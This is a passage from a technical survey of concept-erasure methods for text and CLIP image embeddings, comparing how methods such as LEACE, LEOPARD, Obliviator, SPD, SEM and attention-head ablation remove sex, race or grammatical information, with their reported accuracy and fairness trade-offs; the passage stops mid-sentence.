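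The first remedy was to apply linear erasure to nonlinear features. A kernel method in effect expands the embedding into a long list of features, such as squares and products of its coordinates, and erases the attribute from that list. In the example above, it would also equalise the average of the squared coordinate. However, each kernel has its own list, and *LEACE* notes that erasers fitted with one kernel do not work well against probes that use another. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, add that a probe using the same features can still recover the attribute by combining them nonlinearly.

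Density matching sets a stricter goal, which is to make the whole distribution of embeddings the same for every group. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, measure the remaining difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For women's embeddings x and x′ and men's embeddings y and y′ it is

$$\text{MMD}^2=E\,k(x,x')+E\,k(y,y')-2\,E\,k(x,y)$$

where k is a similarity score that is close to 1 for nearby embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. If women's embeddings are more similar to each other than to men's, the result tends to be positive. With the Gaussian score that they use, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

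Their method, LEOPARD, searches for an orthogonal projection onto r dimensions that makes this quantity small. The user chooses r, and a smaller r usually means less leakage but more damage. It works better after a first pass with an orthogonal version of LEACE, because MMD doesn't explicitly force the averages to match. They compared it on Bias in Bios with FaRM and KRaM, two earlier methods that train a neural network to spread out the embeddings within each group:

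| Eraser | Gender accuracy of a nonlinear probe | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD with r = 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD with r = 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |

All of these methods lose far more occupation accuracy than linear erasure does. LEOPARD did worse than FaRM and KRaM on DIAL, a set of tweets labelled for sentiment and "race", where the race label records whether the tweet is in African American or Standard American English. After erasure with LEOPARD, a nonlinear probe predicted the race label with 57.2% accuracy and sentiment accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 53.7% and 73.9% for FaRM and KRaM. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to LEOPARD's use of a linear projection, which can only remove whole directions.

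### Obliviator and the cost of nonlinear erasure

Akbari and colleagues use a neural network as the eraser in their method, Obliviator. To measure how much the embedding still depends on the attribute, they use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For n examples, it is

$$\text{HSIC}=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\text{trace}(KHLH)$$

where K lists how similar each pair of embeddings is, L lists how similar their attribute labels are, and H subtracts averages. The value is high when people of the same gender also tend to have similar embeddings. With suitable similarity scores, it is zero in the full population only if the embedding and the attribute are statistically independent, in which case no probe of any kind could succeed.

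Each round of Obliviator has two steps. In the first, a small neural network learns to transform the embeddings so that their HSIC with the attribute falls while their HSIC with the original embeddings, and with any task labels, stays high. The second step takes the network's output features that are uncorrelated with the attribute and keeps those most related to the information worth preserving. These features become the input to the next round.

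Because Obliviator erases gradually, Akbari and colleagues could record task accuracy at each level of leakage, which they call the cost of erasure. The cost depended heavily on the data. In one experiment they selected tweets so that a given share of the happy ones were in African American English and the same share of the sad ones were in Standard American English. The table shows sentiment accuracy after enough erasure to bring the race probe down to each level:

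| Share | Before erasure | Race probe at 75% | Race probe at 65% | Race probe at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 74.7% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 70.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

Erasing race almost completely lowered performance on sentiment prediction by less than one point when race and sentiment were unrelated, but by nearly 15 points at a share of 80%.

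Akbari and colleagues attribute this to skewed samples giving a biased estimate of the true dependence. But much of the loss in sentiment accuracy may have been unavoidable. Suppose the test tweets have the same 80% skew and the sentiment classifier's mistakes are unrelated to race. If the classifier is correct on a share s of the tweets, its answers also predict race correctly on a share 0.2 + 0.6s. Keeping race accuracy at 55% limits s to about 58%, almost exactly what Obliviator achieved.

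How much erasure damages embeddings also depends on the language model. On Bias in Bios, erasure using occupation labels only mildly damaged embeddings from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, but damaged BERT's more. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off depends partly on how a model arranges its information, not only on how gender and occupation are correlated in the world.

After Obliviator, probes did no better than chance, whereas after the best earlier method in the comparison, they could still predict gender from BERT's embeddings with accuracy about 8 points above chance. Saillenfest and Lemberger had measured only 3 points above chance for KRaM. The choice of probes may explain part of the difference between these two figures, since Akbari and colleagues report the highest accuracy among ten probes of two types, while Saillenfest and Lemberger average five runs of one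 type. Akbari and colleagues did not include LEOPARD in their comparison.

These results don't prove that the information is gone. *LEACE* conjectures that, without detailed knowledge of how the data were generated, no one can protect an attribute against every nonlinear probe unless they destroy the embedding. In the worst case, the embedding could contain the attribute in encrypted form, which no practical test would detect. Akbari and colleagues found a simpler case when they tried a deeper network in a single step. Neural-network probes did no better than guessing, but a support vector machine, another type of probe, was still about 80% accurate.

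### What a later classifier can still reveal

People usually erase an attribute so that they can train a classifier for another task on the edited embeddings. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, asked whether that classifier's labels can still reveal the attribute. Log-linear guardedness means that logistic regression can't predict the attribute from the embedding appreciably better than a constant guess.

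If the later classifier is linear and has only two labels, its output can't reveal much about a person's group. Suppose the groups are equally large and no linear classifier predicts the group with more than 51% accuracy. A linear classifier that sorts biographies into "nurse" and "doctor" also predicts gender if "nurse" is read as "female". Its accuracy at predicting gender is 50% plus half of its demographic parity gap, so the gap can't exceed 2 percentage points, even if most of the nurses in the data are women.

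With more labels, the protection can fail completely. Suppose that women's embeddings lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men's at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both groups average (0, 0), and no linear predictor of gender has a lower loss than a constant guess. But a classifier with four labels, using those four points as its weights, gives each cluster its own label, so gender can be inferred from the label. Although each label's score is a linear function of the embedding, choosing the highest of four scores is not a linear operation.

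To see whether this could happen with real embeddings, Ravfogel and colleagues used R-LACE to erase gender from BERT's embeddings of the biographies. They then trained a classifier with arbitrary labels to reveal as much about gender as possible. Four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all of the gender information. This is a worst case, because an ordinary classifier is trained to predict occupations, not to reveal gender. When they trained ordinary classifiers on 15 random pairs of occupations, the predictions revealed little about gender. Log-linear guardedness therefore limits what a two-label classifier can reveal, but this guarantee doesn't extend to a classifier that chooses among 28 occupations.

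### Testing whether a language model uses a concept

Many researchers erase concepts to learn how a language model works, not to make it fairer. A probe can't show whether the model uses a concept, such as a word's part of speech. In amnesic probing, a method from 2021, researchers erase the concept from one layer and check whether the model's predictions get worse.

The results of amnesic probing can depend on the eraser. *LEACE* repeated an amnesic probing experiment on BERT with 18 parts of speech. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some linear information about the parts of speech, while LEACE removed all of it with 17. INLP damaged BERT's predictions most at layer 6, whereas LEACE did little damage before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. The INLP result probably reflects the loss of hundreds of dimensions more than the loss of part-of-speech information.

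Erasing a concept from one layer may not be enough, because later layers can work it out again from what remains. Concept scrubbing, which *LEACE* introduced, erases it from every layer. Each edit changes the vectors that reach the next layer, so the procedure fits an eraser to the first layer, applies it, computes the second layer from the edited vectors, and continues in this way to the end. The table shows how well several models predicted text after scrubbing. The unit is bits per byte of text, and lower is better:

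| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions erased | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Parts of speech erased with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| Parts of speech erased with SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |
| Predicting from word frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Erasing random directions did almost no harm, so the models evidently rely on parts of speech. SAL is an orthogonal projection that removes the same directions as LEACE when given the same vectors. SAL did much more damage than LEACE, probably because it moves the vectors further and the later layers had not been adapted to this. But LEACE can make some vectors longer, and in early experiments they grew without limit at certain layers until the researchers mixed in some of SAL's projection.

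Another difficulty is that concepts go together. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, imagine a language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The choice of verb then reveals the number, even after an eraser has removed the direction that encodes number. To get rid of all the information about number, the eraser would have to delete the verb's identity too. (The same problem arises with skateboards and men in pictures.)

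They avoid it by splitting each embedding into a concept part and a remainder, and then combining the concept part from one text with the remainder from another. This breaks the correlation, so they can measure how much each part contributes to the model's own predictions. A good split has to meet four conditions:

- **Erasure:** the remainder contains no information about the concept.
- **Encapsulation:** the concept part contains all of it.
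- **Stability:** the remainder preserves the other information.
- **Containment:** the concept part contains nothing else.

The single direction that LEACE found for English verbs contained a large share of the information about whether the verb was singular or plural, and most other information lay outside it. By changing the embedding along that direction, Guerner and colleagues could also control whether two language models produced a singular or a plural verb. The same intervention did not work for grammatical gender in French.

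### Fairer occupation classifiers

On Bias in Bios, researchers usually measure fairness with the true-positive-rate gap. For each occupation, this is the difference between the share of women and the share of men whom the classifier correctly assigns to it. To summarise all 28 occupations, they square the gaps, average them and take the square root. The starting values differ between papers, so the table is best read along each row:

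| Eraser | Occupation accuracy | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, 100 directions | 79.1% → 71.9% | 0.145 → 0.099 |
| R-LACE, one direction | 79.1% → 78.9% | 0.145 → 0.109 |
| LEACE, same classifier as before | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 |
| LEACE, retrained classifier | 79.3% → 78.1% | 0.198 → 0.158 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD with r = 250 | 79.5% → 70.1% | 0.156 → 0.106 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD with r = 50 | 79.5% → 54.1% | 0.156 → 0.082 |

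LEACE more than halved the gap when the occupation classifier was apparently not retrained after the edit. With retraining, the gap fell by only a fifth, presumably because the new classifier had learned to use the information that remained. Obliviator reduced the gap much further, from 0.157 to 0.046, but it reduced occupation accuracy more than linear erasure did.

An attribute can also become unreadable to linear probes with almost no gain in fairness. When Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict occupations and then applied R-LACE, the gender probe's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 54.6%, but the true-positive-rate gap between women and men only fell from 0.123 to 0.117. Linear guardedness gives women and men the same average embedding overall, but not within an occupation such as surgeon, which is where the gap is measured.

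## Finding and suppressing race or sex in an image embedding

Erasing race or sex from an image embedding requires deciding what to change. Researchers have proposed that CLIP stores race or sex in a few of the embedding's numbers, in a handful of directions, in the difference between two captions, in features that a second network can extract, or in particular components of the encoder. Each proposal leads to a different edit, and how well that edit works is evidence for or against the proposal.

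### Single coordinates

CLIP's ViT-B/32 version represents each image as 512 numbers, or coordinates. If only some of them contained information about sex, deleting those would be enough to remove it. *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2021) introduced a method based on this idea, called CLIP-clip. It takes sex labels from captions and estimates the mutual information between each coordinate and the label, which is how much knowing the coordinate reduces uncertainty about the label. It then deletes the 100 coordinates with the highest mutual information from both image and text embeddings, and compares the embeddings using the remaining coordinates. Because CLIP-clip scores coordinates one at a time, it can miss information that two coordinates contain only in combination.

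SFID (selective feature imputation for debiasing), the method of Jung and colleagues, scores the coordinates together:

1. Train a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to predict the attribute from embeddings of FairFace pictures.
2. Select the coordinates that contribute most to the forest's predictions.
3. Find pictures on which the forest is unsure (a confidence of 0.7 or less) and average their embeddings.
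4. In every new embedding, replace the selected coordinates with the values from that average.

Jung and colleagues selected 50 coordinates. Zhao and colleagues tested the method with 100, which they describe as the default in its published code.

The replacement values are meant to be neutral because they come from faces whose sex the forest could not determine. Jung and colleagues compared these values with zeros and random noise on XVLM, another vision-language model. The neutral values were better than zeros for image search but slightly worse for labelling occupations. In search, the right picture came first for 81.4% of texts before the edit, 73.8% with neutral values and 71.6% with zeros. Labelling accuracy was 55.7% before the edit, 53.7% with neutral values, 54.7% with zeros and 42.9% with noise. The choice between zeros and neutral values makes no difference to a probe, because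 either way every picture gets the same values, which therefore contain no information about anyone.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether the selected coordinates were specific to one attribute. On FairFace, the 100 coordinates for sex included 37 of the 100 for race and 31 of the 100 for age. The sets for race and age shared 20. Two random sets of 100 would share about 19.5, so only the overlaps with sex are clearly larger than chance. The selection also depended on the training images, since the forests for sex trained on FACET and on FairFace shared only 40 of their top 100 coordinates.

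After SFID replaced the 100 coordinates for sex, their probes predicted race and age almost as well as before. Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 71.3% for race and from 60.2% to 59.9% for age. These results don't support their inference from the overlaps that suppressing sex with SFID must damage information about race and age. But the edit hardly affected sex either, as accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 94.0%.

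A rough calculation gives an idea of how redundant the coordinates are. If 512 independent coordinates contributed equally to a probe with 94.7% accuracy, deleting any 100 of them would lower its accuracy to about 93%. SFID removed the 100 that the forest found most useful and lowered it by less. The remaining coordinates therefore probably repeat much of what the deleted ones contained. (SFID still made search results almost as balanced as Zhao and colleagues' own method did, presumably because CLIP compares the edited embeddings as they are, without learning to use what remains.)

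### A small set of directions

A direction can combine all 512 coordinates, each with its own weight. Zhao and colleagues' method, SPD (subspace projection debiasing), finds such directions with INLP, which repeatedly trains a linear probe and removes the directions it uses. With the removed directions as the rows of a matrix U, all at right angles and of length 1, SPD changes an embedding x to

$$x''=x-U^{\top}Ux+U^{\top}U\,\bar{x}_{\text{low}}$$

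The second term removes the part of x that lies along those directions. The third replaces it with the corresponding part of a neutral average, computed from images that a random forest classifies with low confidence, as in SFID. SFID is the special case in which each row of U selects a single coordinate.

SPD puts back the same part for every picture, so when CLIP chooses among labels, this part only shifts each label's score by a fixed amount, much like changing a threshold. Restoring it raised accuracy on FACET from 51.0% to 51.3% with ViT-B/32 and from 50.2% to 51.4% with CLIP's ResNet-50 version.

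Zhao and colleagues trained new linear probes after each edit. The table gives their accuracy in percent:

| Attribute removed | Probe for | No edit | SFID | SPD, 1 direction | SPD, 5 directions | SPD, 10 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Sex | 94.7 | 94.0 | 92.9 | 67.7 | 59.3 |
| Sex | Race | 71.4 | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| Sex | Age | 60.2 | 59.9 | 60.2 | 60.1 | 59.8 |
| Race | Race | 71.4 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 27.5 | 19.1 |
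| Race | Sex | 94.7 | 94.5 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 68.3 |
| Race | Age | 60.2 | 60.2 | 60.3 | 59.9 | 47.5 |
| Age | Age | 60.2 | 59.6 | 60.2 | 30.0 | 29.6 |
| Age | Race | 71.4 | 71.2 | 71.5 | 69.6 | 30.8 |
| Age | Sex | 94.7 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 94.0 | 55.5 |

With five directions removed, SPD suppressed the chosen attribute far more than SFID did, and the other two attributes lost less than two points. With ten, removing race or age damaged the other attributes a lot, while removing sex barely affected them. Removing ten age directions lowered the sex probe's accuracy to 55.5%, compared with 59.3% after removing ten sex directions.

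Removing the last five age directions seems to have done harm without any benefit, since the age probe's accuracy had already fallen to 30.0% after the first five. Chance would be 11.1% if the nine age groups were equally large, but FairFace balances its pictures by race, not by age. Always guessing the largest age group would score above 11.1%, so the probe may already have been doing no better than that kind of guessing.

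Zhao and colleagues attribute the damage to the later directions being more entangled with other attributes. The way they count directions may also contribute. As printed, their algorithm removes up to one direction per group in each round, so up to nine for age, seven for race and two for sex. The paper describes the "ten" in the experiment as directions, but if they were rounds, the edits for age and race would have removed many more directions than the edit for sex.

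Zhao and colleagues also conclude that CLIP spreads each attribute over several directions, because removing one direction changed little. This doesn't follow for sex, because removing one direction is enough for linear guardedness when there are two groups, but INLP usually doesn't pick that direction first. Seven race groups can require up to six directions and nine age groups up to eight, so a subspace describes those attributes better. Zhao and colleagues did not compare SPD with LEACE, which would have shown how many of the five directions for sex were necessary.

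The researchers chose five directions for downstream tasks. In a search test with ResNet-50, increasing the number from five to ten did not make the results more balanced, and it lowered the share of texts for which the correct image ranked first from 57.0% to 55.3%. They tested leakage only with linear probes, and as *KINDER* (2026) points out, the guarantees of projection methods generally hold only for restricted families of predictors.

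*DeAR* (Seth, Hemani and Agarwal, 2023) also edits the whole embedding, using an edit learned by training. It first trains a small neural network to recognise race, sex and age from CLIP's image embeddings. It then freezes that classifier and trains a linear layer, whose output is added to each embedding, with three aims: the classifier should be wrong, it should not be confident in any answer, and the embedding should change as little as possible. This treats all three attributes at once. However, an edit can make one fixed classifier wrong without removing any information. For example, if the edit made men's embeddings look like women's and women's look like men's, the classifier would misidentify sex, but a new probe would still recover it by learning the reversed rule.

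To justify a linear edit, Seth and colleagues trained a regression that took the difference between a woman's and a man's image embeddings and predicted the difference between the text embeddings of "photo of a woman" and "photo of a man". The error was below one in a million. But the target was the same vector for all 10,000 pairs of pictures, so a regression with a constant term could have predicted it without using the pictures.

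### Directions from captions

CLIP offers a way to find an attribute's direction without labelled pictures, because its text encoder places "a photo of a man" in the same space as the photographs. Chuang and colleagues use the embeddings of such texts as the columns of a matrix A and compute the projection

$$P_0=I-A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

which removes everything that lies along those embeddings. They apply it to the text embeddings of the labels and leave the pictures alone. For an image embedding x and a label embedding t,

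$$x\cdot(P_0t)=(P_0x)\cdot t$$

so editing the text has the same effect on the dot product as editing the picture. The cosine similarities can still differ, because the two edits change the lengths of different vectors. A probe trained on the image embeddings would find as much information about sex as before.

The labels need correcting. In CelebA's hair-colour task, one label was closer to the text for "male" than to the text for "female" (cosine similarities of 0.83 and 0.78), and the other was closer to "female" (0.85, against 0.77 for "male").

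This projection has a weakness, which is that it also removes what the texts for "male" and "female" have in common. Suppose "a photo of a male doctor" has the embedding (0.9, 0.4) and "a photo of a female doctor" has (0.9, −0.4), where the first coordinate stands for being a doctor. Removing both vectors removes the entire plane, including the doctor coordinate. Removing only their difference, (0, 0.8), leaves that coordinate intact.

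*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism, and measurements in *SEM* (Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) are consistent with it. Guimard and colleagues embedded texts for 100 professions in male, female and neutral versions. After the projection, the gendered texts had an average similarity of only 0.415 to the neutral ones. The male and female versions of the same profession became less alike, with similarity falling from 0.956 to 0.916, although the edit was meant to make them more alike.

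Chuang and colleagues had noticed that the plain projection was unreliable, and they corrected it with pairs of texts that ought to mean the same once sex is gone, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". Their calibrated projection is the matrix P that minimises

$$\|P-P_0\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\|P\,d_k\|^2$$

where n is the number of pairs and d_k is the difference between the two embeddings in pair k. The first term keeps P close to the plain projection, and the second pulls the members of each pair together. Setting the derivative to zero gives

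$$P^*=P_0\Big(I+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}d_k\,d_k^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse shrinks the directions in which the pairs differ and leaves the others unchanged. For example, if there is a single pair and its difference d has squared length 0.1, λ = 90 shrinks the component along d to 1/(1 + 90 × 0.1), or a tenth, of its original size. The method then applies the plain projection to the result.

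The calibrated projection seems to help on the hair-colour task, though how much depends on the model. With CLIP's ViT-L/14 version, worst-group accuracy was 72.8% without an edit, 71.1% with the plain projection and 76.1% with the calibrated one. With ResNet-50, the reported figures are 75.9%, 61.4% and 82.2%. The 61.4% may be a mistake, because that entry's worst-group accuracy, average accuracy and gap are identical to those for a dataset of birds with a different version of CLIP. When Guimard and colleagues repeated the test, the calibrated projection improved on unedited CLIP by 3.4 points with a higher-resolution ViT-L/14 but by only 0.7 points with ViT-B/16.

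### A closed-form edit with a utility guarantee

Lian and colleagues remove only the differences between groups from both image and text embeddings. GPT-5 writes a text for each group, such as "a photo of a male doctor", and several rephrasings of it. They then average the embeddings of each group's texts, and the differences between these averages define the attribute directions.

They scale every embedding to length 1. Let p be the length of its component along the attribute directions and q the length of the rest, so that p² + q² = 1. The edit keeps both components pointing the same way but changes their lengths to α and √(1 − α²). With α = p nothing changes, and with α = 0 the attribute component disappears. They measure the loss of useful content as one minus the cosine similarity between the edited and the original embedding:

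$$V(\alpha)=1-\alpha p-\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,q$$

Complete removal costs 1 − q. Their solution chooses α so that the share of the attribute component that remains equals the share of this maximum cost that the edit incurs:

$$\frac{\alpha}{p}=\frac{V(\alpha)}{1-q}$$

This equation has an exact solution, which is why the method needs no training or tuning:

$$\alpha^*=\frac{E-q\sqrt{E^2-p^2}}{E^2+q^2},\qquad E=p+\frac{1-q}{p}$$

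For p = 0.6 and q = 0.8, α* is about 0.24. The edit then keeps 40% of the attribute component, with a loss of 0.08, compared with 0.2 for removing the component completely. It keeps about 38% when p is small and more when p is large.

So the method always leaves more than a third of the component it targets. Because it also keeps the component's sign, a linear probe could learn to scale the component back up. The method reduces the influence of sex on CLIP's comparisons, but it hardly counts as erasure by the standard of guardedness.

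The utility guarantee limits how much the similarity between a picture and a text can change:

$$\big|\,u_I\cdot u_T-e_I\cdot e_T\,\big|\ \le\ \sqrt{2V_I}+\sqrt{2V_T}$$

Here e and u are the original and edited embeddings, I and T stand for image and text, and V_I and V_T are the two losses. The bound is too loose to guarantee that a picture keeps its label. Even if the attribute component is only p = 0.1 in both embeddings, the bound allows a score to change by about 0.12, while the scores for "nurse" and "doctor" may differ by only 0.02. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is geometric and doesn't extend to measures of task performance.

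Performance still mostly held up in their experiments. With ViT-L/14, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on FACET's occupations went from 70.8% to 70.7%. The share of searches with the right picture in the top five fell from 91.0% to 90.4% on Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs, and from 83.8% to 81.1% on COCO.

They also tested whether both the image and text embeddings need editing. On Flickr30K, the skew of search results by sex was 0.203 without an edit, 0.134 after editing only the image embeddings, 0.133 after editing only the text embeddings and 0.118 after editing both. Editing either one alone therefore achieved most of the reduction, as expected if the effect comes mainly from the dot product between the two.

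### Sparse features

Guimard and colleagues argue that directions in CLIP's embedding space mix sex with content such as occupation, and that it is better to separate the two before editing. Their method, SEM (sparse embedding modulation), uses a sparse autoencoder. This network rewrites an embedding as a much longer list of features, few of which are active at a time, and then reconstructs the embedding from them. They trained one with 16,384 features on 8.5 million captions. Like Chuang and colleagues, they edit only text embeddings.

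To measure how mixed the information is, they trained a probe to recognise a person's profession and then a second probe to predict race or sex from the first one's scores. The disentanglement score is

$$D=1-\frac{\text{acc}_{\text{scores}}-\text{chance}}{\text{acc}_{\text{direct}}-\text{chance}}$$

where acc_direct is the accuracy of a probe that sees all the features. If a direct probe for sex is right 95% of the time and the second probe 90%, D is 1 − 40/45, or 11%. CLIP's embeddings scored as low as 5% to 15%. The sparse features scored 1.7 to 2.6 times higher than CLIP's embeddings for sex and over five times higher for race. Race and sex were just as readable from the sparse features as from the original embedding, so the autoencoder separates information and doesn't by itself remove any.

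SEM edits the text for a query, such as "a photo of a doctor", in four steps:

1. Give each feature a content score, the share of a set of varied neutral texts in which it is less active than in the query.
2. Give it a bias score, which is high if the feature is more active for one group ("a photo of a man") than for both the neutral texts and the other groups.
3. Compute M = (1 + content score − bias score)².
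4. Multiply the feature's activity by M and add (1 − M) times its typical activity in the neutral texts.

A feature with a content score of 0.2 and a bias score of 0.9 gets M = 0.09, so its typical value replaces most of its activity. If the scores are reversed, M is 2.89, which greatly amplifies the feature. This amplification matters more on the bird dataset, where the background is misleading, than on CelebA. Without the content score, worst-group accuracy fell from 62.4% to 44.5% on the bird dataset and from 82.4% to 81.2% on CelebA.

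With ViT-B/16, SEM raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA's hair-colour task from 61.2% to 70.9%, while the plain projection left it at 60.9%. In image search the results were less consistent. Guimard and colleagues searched FairFace for stereotype texts such as "a photo of a criminal" and measured how far the mix of people in the top 500 results was from the target mix, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero means no difference). The table shows two versions of SEM, one that uses texts naming the groups and one that uses only rephrasings of the query:

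| Edit | Race, ViT-B/16 | Sex, ViT-B/16 | Race, ViT-L/14 | Sex, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.139 | 0.244 | 0.114 |
| Plain projection | 0.313 | 0.335 | 0.213 | 0.034 |
| SEM with group texts | 0.231 | 0.097 | 0.194 | 0.097 |
| SEM with rephrasings only | 0.170 | 0.087 | 0.146 | 0.122 |

The version of SEM without group texts has no information about which attribute to suppress, so it weakens every feature that isn't important to the query. Yet it reduced the imbalance by race more than the version that identifies race features. Some of SEM's benefit must therefore come from simplifying the query, and its success is only weak evidence that the autoencoder isolates race in particular features.

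### Attention heads in the encoder

The methods described so far edit a finished embedding. CLIP's image encoder is often a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and processes them in layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which collect information from different patches. The final embedding is the sum of the contributions from all the heads and the other parts of the network, so researchers can also change one head's contribution and keep the rest.

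In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) looked for signals of sex and age, but not race, in the 384 attention heads of a ViT-L/14. For each head and occupation, they compared the head's average contribution with text embeddings for the occupation and for words such as "woman" or "elderly". They flagged heads that matched one demographic group much better than the others. To test a flagged head, they replaced its contribution with its average over all pictures (mean ablation).

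They measured bias on 42 FACET occupations with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 to 1 and here describes how strongly the predicted label depends on the group among people with the same true occupation:

| Edit | Accuracy | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| None, measured for sex | 64.3% | 0.381 |
| Four suspected sex heads | 64.7% | 0.362 |
| Four random heads from the same layers | 64.2% | 0.381 |
| None, measured for age | 64.3% | 0.224 |
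| Three suspected age heads | 64.5% | 0.222 |
| Three random heads from the same layers | 63.9% | 0.226 |

The overall change for sex was small, but the change for some occupations was large. Before the edit, CLIP labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses and 13.4% as doctors. Afterwards the figures were 55.3% and 29.6%, while those for male doctors hardly changed. A single head in the last layer was responsible for most of this change. The edit also lowered accuracy for nurses by 5.4 points. Yasser and colleagues recommend ablation for diagnosis and not as a remedy, because suppressing a head can move the bias to another label.

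They found no such heads for age. CLIP recognised 89.3% of young guards but only 44.8% of the 29 older ones, and ablating the suspected heads did not change the figure for older guards. They leave open whether CLIP spreads age over many heads or whether their search missed the right ones. Age was not especially hard to remove from the finished embedding, where five of SPD's directions were enough to halve the probe's accuracy. An attribute can apparently be easy to find in the finished embedding even if no single head contributes much of it.

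Yasser and colleagues chose their thresholds for flagging heads from 2,400 combinations, using the same pictures and the same measure of bias as in the final test. They did not select the random heads this way, so the comparison favors the flagged heads. For sex, the improvement is about nine times the standard deviation among the random sets, so selection is unlikely to explain all of it. For age, the improvement is tiny, and selection could easily explain it.

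Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, turned head ablation into a remedy called Locate-Then-Correct. They take pictures that go against a stereotype and compare the ones that CLIP labels correctly with the ones it gets wrong. Heads that contribute relatively more to the score for the true label when CLIP is right probably carry the occupation, and heads for which the comparison goes the other way probably carry the misleading attribute. The method then makes two changes:

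1. It replaces the contributions of the misleading heads with their averages.
2. It strengthens the occupation heads along directions taken from text descriptions of the occupations, which GPT-4o writes.

They tested it on artificial pictures of men and women in 152 occupations. For the ten occupations with the largest differences in accuracy between the sexes, the average difference with ViT-B/16 was 74.0 points without an edit, 36.2 with the calibrated projection and 10.0 with Locate-Then-Correct. Over all the occupations, the two methods were much closer, at 10.2 points with the calibrated projection and 9.4 with Locate-Then-Correct, and with ViT-L/14 the calibrated projection was slightly better (9.2 against 9.8).

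Ablation alone helped, but less than strengthening the occupation heads alone, so the size of these gains doesn't show that the method removes sex especially well. Yeo and colleagues also tested search on FairFace, using only ablation because the texts named no occupations. The skew by sex fell from 0.313 to 0.168 with ViT-B/16, but only from 0.301 to 0.262 with ViT-L/14, where the calibrated projection lowered it to 0.214.

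Their experiments on birds suggest that CLIP sometimes has one head that represents an attribute and another that represents its association with the label. Ablating the second weakened the link between water and waterbirds but hardly affected CLIP's ability to recognise water. For sex, the same heads represented both, so they found no way to remove the association with occupations without also removing information about sex.

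### Labels, training and prompts

The methods differ in what a user has to supply. Papers often describe a method as "training-free" if it leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, even if it trains a separate classifier. For this reason Zhao and colleagues count SFID as training-free and Lian and colleagues do not. The table lists any training at all:

| Method | What it edits | Race or sex labels | Training | Text prompts |
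|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-clip | Image and text coordinates | Yes, from captions | None, only statistics | No |
| SFID | Image or text coordinates | Yes | Random forest | No |
| SPD | Directions in image or text embeddings | Yes | Linear probes and random forest | No |
| DeAR | Whole image embedding | Yes | Classifier and linear layer | No |
| Plain projection | Text embeddings | No | None | Group names |
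| Calibrated projection | Text embeddings | No | None | Group names and matched pairs |
| Closed-form edit | Image and text embeddings | No | None | Written by a language model |
| SEM | Sparse features of text | No | Autoencoder, once per CLIP model | Group names, rephrasings or both |
| Ablation by Yasser and colleagues | Attention heads | Yes, to choose thresholds | None | Group and occupation names |
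| Locate-Then-Correct | Attention heads | Yes, or CLIP's guesses | None | Occupation descriptions |

Lian and colleagues compared several of these methods and found that those using labels did not perform systematically better. They suggest that the labelled pictures often differ too much from the test pictures. SFID, for example, learns from close-up faces in FairFace, but the test pictures in FACET show whole people in varied scenes. CLIP-clip, which also uses labels, still produced the most balanced search results, slightly ahead of the closed-form edit. However, on Flickr30K it lowered the share of searches with the right picture in the top five from 91.0% to 87.7%.

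When labels are missing, CLIP can sometimes supply them. Yeo and colleagues replaced the true sex labels of their artificial pictures with CLIP's guesses, which were 99% accurate, and the results stayed the same. Using CLIP's guesses would be riskier for race, since the original CLIP was poor at recognising white faces as white.

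## What removing one attribute does to the others

Removing one attribute from an embedding can damage the others, as happened to sex when SPD deleted ten directions for age. It can also increase bias along another attribute. In MIT News' *Solving the “Whac-a-mole dilemma”* (2026), the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi says that removing racial bias from a search for pictures of clinical staff could amplify bias by sex. Gerych, Ghassemi and their colleagues trace the effect to projection.

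### Why projection enlarges other biases

Let v be the embedding of a search text, such as "a photo of a nurse", and let d₁ and d₂ be directions of length 1 for two racial groups. Gerych and colleagues define the bias of v toward the first group as a difference between cosine similarities:

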